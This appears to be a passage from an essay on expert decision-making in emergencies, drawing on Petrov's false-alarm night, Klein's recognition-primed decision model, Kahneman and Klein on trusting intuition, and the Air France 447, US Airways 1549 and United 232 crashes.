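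Petrov's argument about the five missiles works like a calculation with base rates. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm was 1 in 1,000. If the system detected every real attack, an alarm would mean about a 9% chance that missiles were coming. If only 1 attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, but half of all false alarms would look like that, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Petrov had no records from which to estimate the real figures. A computer could do this calculation, but only after someone thought to ask what a real attack would look like.

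Petrov's premise that a real first strike would involve many missiles could have been wrong, because an enemy might fire a few first to destroy command posts. He was also lucky that the false alarm showed only a few missiles. By the same reasoning, he would have believed a report of 500. In 1979 an American system mistakenly showed a massive Soviet attack, and officers dismissed it after checking it against other radar and satellite reports.

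Nobody can rerun Petrov's night in a simulator, and most of what the public knows about his thinking comes from interviews he gave years later. His superiors would also have had to decide how to respond, and they might have doubted the alarm too. Petrov, who received a reprimand over his paperwork, was modest about his part, saying "I was in the right place at the right moment" in a 2004 interview quoted by Russia Matters.

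### How experts decide in minutes

The psychologist Gary Klein developed an account of such decisions in the 1980s by interviewing fire commanders about difficult fires. He had expected them to compare two options, but they usually said they had thought of only one.

In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, an expert first recognises the situation as a familiar type. The expert then knows what to look at, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and which action usually works. Before acting, the expert imagines carrying out that action, and adjusts it or moves on to the next idea unless it seems likely to work. If events don't match expectations, the expert reconsiders what type of situation it is. This is fast because the expert needs only one option that is good enough and doesn't have to rank them all.

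Sullenberger's account fits the second half of the model well. He considered LaGuardia, Teterboro and the river more or less in turn, imagined flying to each, and took the first one that seemed to work. The first half, recognition, is harder to apply because neither he nor anyone he had trained with had met this situation before. The model describes how experts decide, but does not by itself show that they have recognised the situation correctly.

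Kahneman and Klein examined when to trust intuition in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009). They had started from opposite views, since Klein had studied experts who did well and Kahneman had studied people's errors. They set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular, with cues that reliably show what is happening or what will work, and the person must have had enough practice with clear feedback to learn those cues.

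Nobody can have practised a first-ever event as a whole, so it seems to fail the second condition, but some of its parts may be familiar. Airline pilots judge speed, height and distance on every approach, under physical laws that don't change, and they soon find out whether they were right. If that practice carries over to a new event, a crew should do well at the parts they have practised and badly at the others.

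### When pilots misread a known emergency

Recognition can fail badly, as it did on Air France Flight 447. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at night at 35,000 feet. The manual covered this emergency. The pilots needed to hold a suitable nose angle and engine power until the readings returned, which took about a minute at most.

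Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The plane climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, found in its final report of 2012 that the crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

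The warning system then became misleading, because at very low measured speeds it treated its readings as invalid and stopped sounding. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot learning from that feedback would conclude that lowering the nose was a mistake.

The BEA reviewed more than a dozen other flights that had lost their speed readings at cruising height, as Flight 447 had, and all of them landed safely. So Flight 447 doesn't show that pilots usually fail in this situation. Flight 1549 is also a single case, so it doesn't show that pilots usually succeed in the kind of emergency its crew faced.

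Flight 447 also shows why comparing pilots with automation by their accident records can be unfair. An autopilot that switches off when its data become unreliable leaves pilots to handle the hardest minutes, and they are then blamed for what happens. Paul and colleagues report that their group's earlier software, which detects faulty sensors and estimates the correct values, worked on data from the flight. The result is promising, but the researchers already knew which sensors had failed.

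The psychologist Stephen Casner, of NASA, and the pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether training carries over to surprises. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) says the question arose from recent fatal crashes in which pilots had not applied skills they had learned. The team put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them three emergencies that pilots routinely practise: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each emergency came once in the form pilots know from training and once in an unfamiliar form.

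The pilots responded correctly and similarly in the familiar versions, but their responses in the unfamiliar ones varied widely and were often less appropriate. Because the same pilots flew both versions, a difference in general ability can't explain this. The sample is too small to show how often airline crews would fail. Even if all 18 pilots had responded correctly, the failure rate could still be up to 15%. But the experiment shows that practising an emergency can teach people to respond to how instructors present it. In standard training, pilots often know which emergency is coming, so they get little practice at recognising it.

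### Does skill in the parts carry over?

Sullenberger handled the familiar parts of the Flight 1549 emergency well, but the parts he had never practised went worse. He kept the plane under control, judged that the airports were out of reach, and divided the work with his first officer. US Airways had taught ditching with classroom slides, never in a simulator. Its pilots practised losing both engines at 25,000 feet, and they always restarted one before they had to land. The NTSB thought the crew would have been better prepared if their training had covered how pilots can misjudge their height over water and how to touch down on it.

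Flight 232 shows the limit of this answer. The crew's existing skills got them to the airport, since they understood how thrust affects a plane and the instructor had experience of landing without flaps. On the final approach, however, the tasks they had to combine interfered with each other. A change in thrust that corrected the direction also disturbed the descent, and it took effect too late for the crew to adjust. The simulator pilots could manage each task separately but could not reliably combine them, even when they knew what was coming. More practice would not have helped much, because the environment did not meet the first of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, as the cues in the last few seconds didn't reliably show which action would work.

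The Casner experiment also shows that recognising a situation is a separate skill, since pilots can know how to recover from a stall and still not notice that they are in one. Training can improve this to some extent. In another simulator experiment, pilots who had trained with unpredictable and varied scenarios did better in an unexpected situation than those who had practised in a predictable order. The NTSB recommended a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude and thought that training for such a failure would make pilots practise deciding which tasks to drop.

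Petrov had much less relevant experience to draw on. He had helped build the warning system and knew it well, which may have made him readier to suspect a fault. But nobody has practised telling a real nuclear attack from a false alarm with feedback afterwards, so his gut feeling meets neither condition. His argument that a war wouldn't begin with five missiles was a theory about what an enemy would do, not a practised intuition, and it happened to lead him to the right conclusion.
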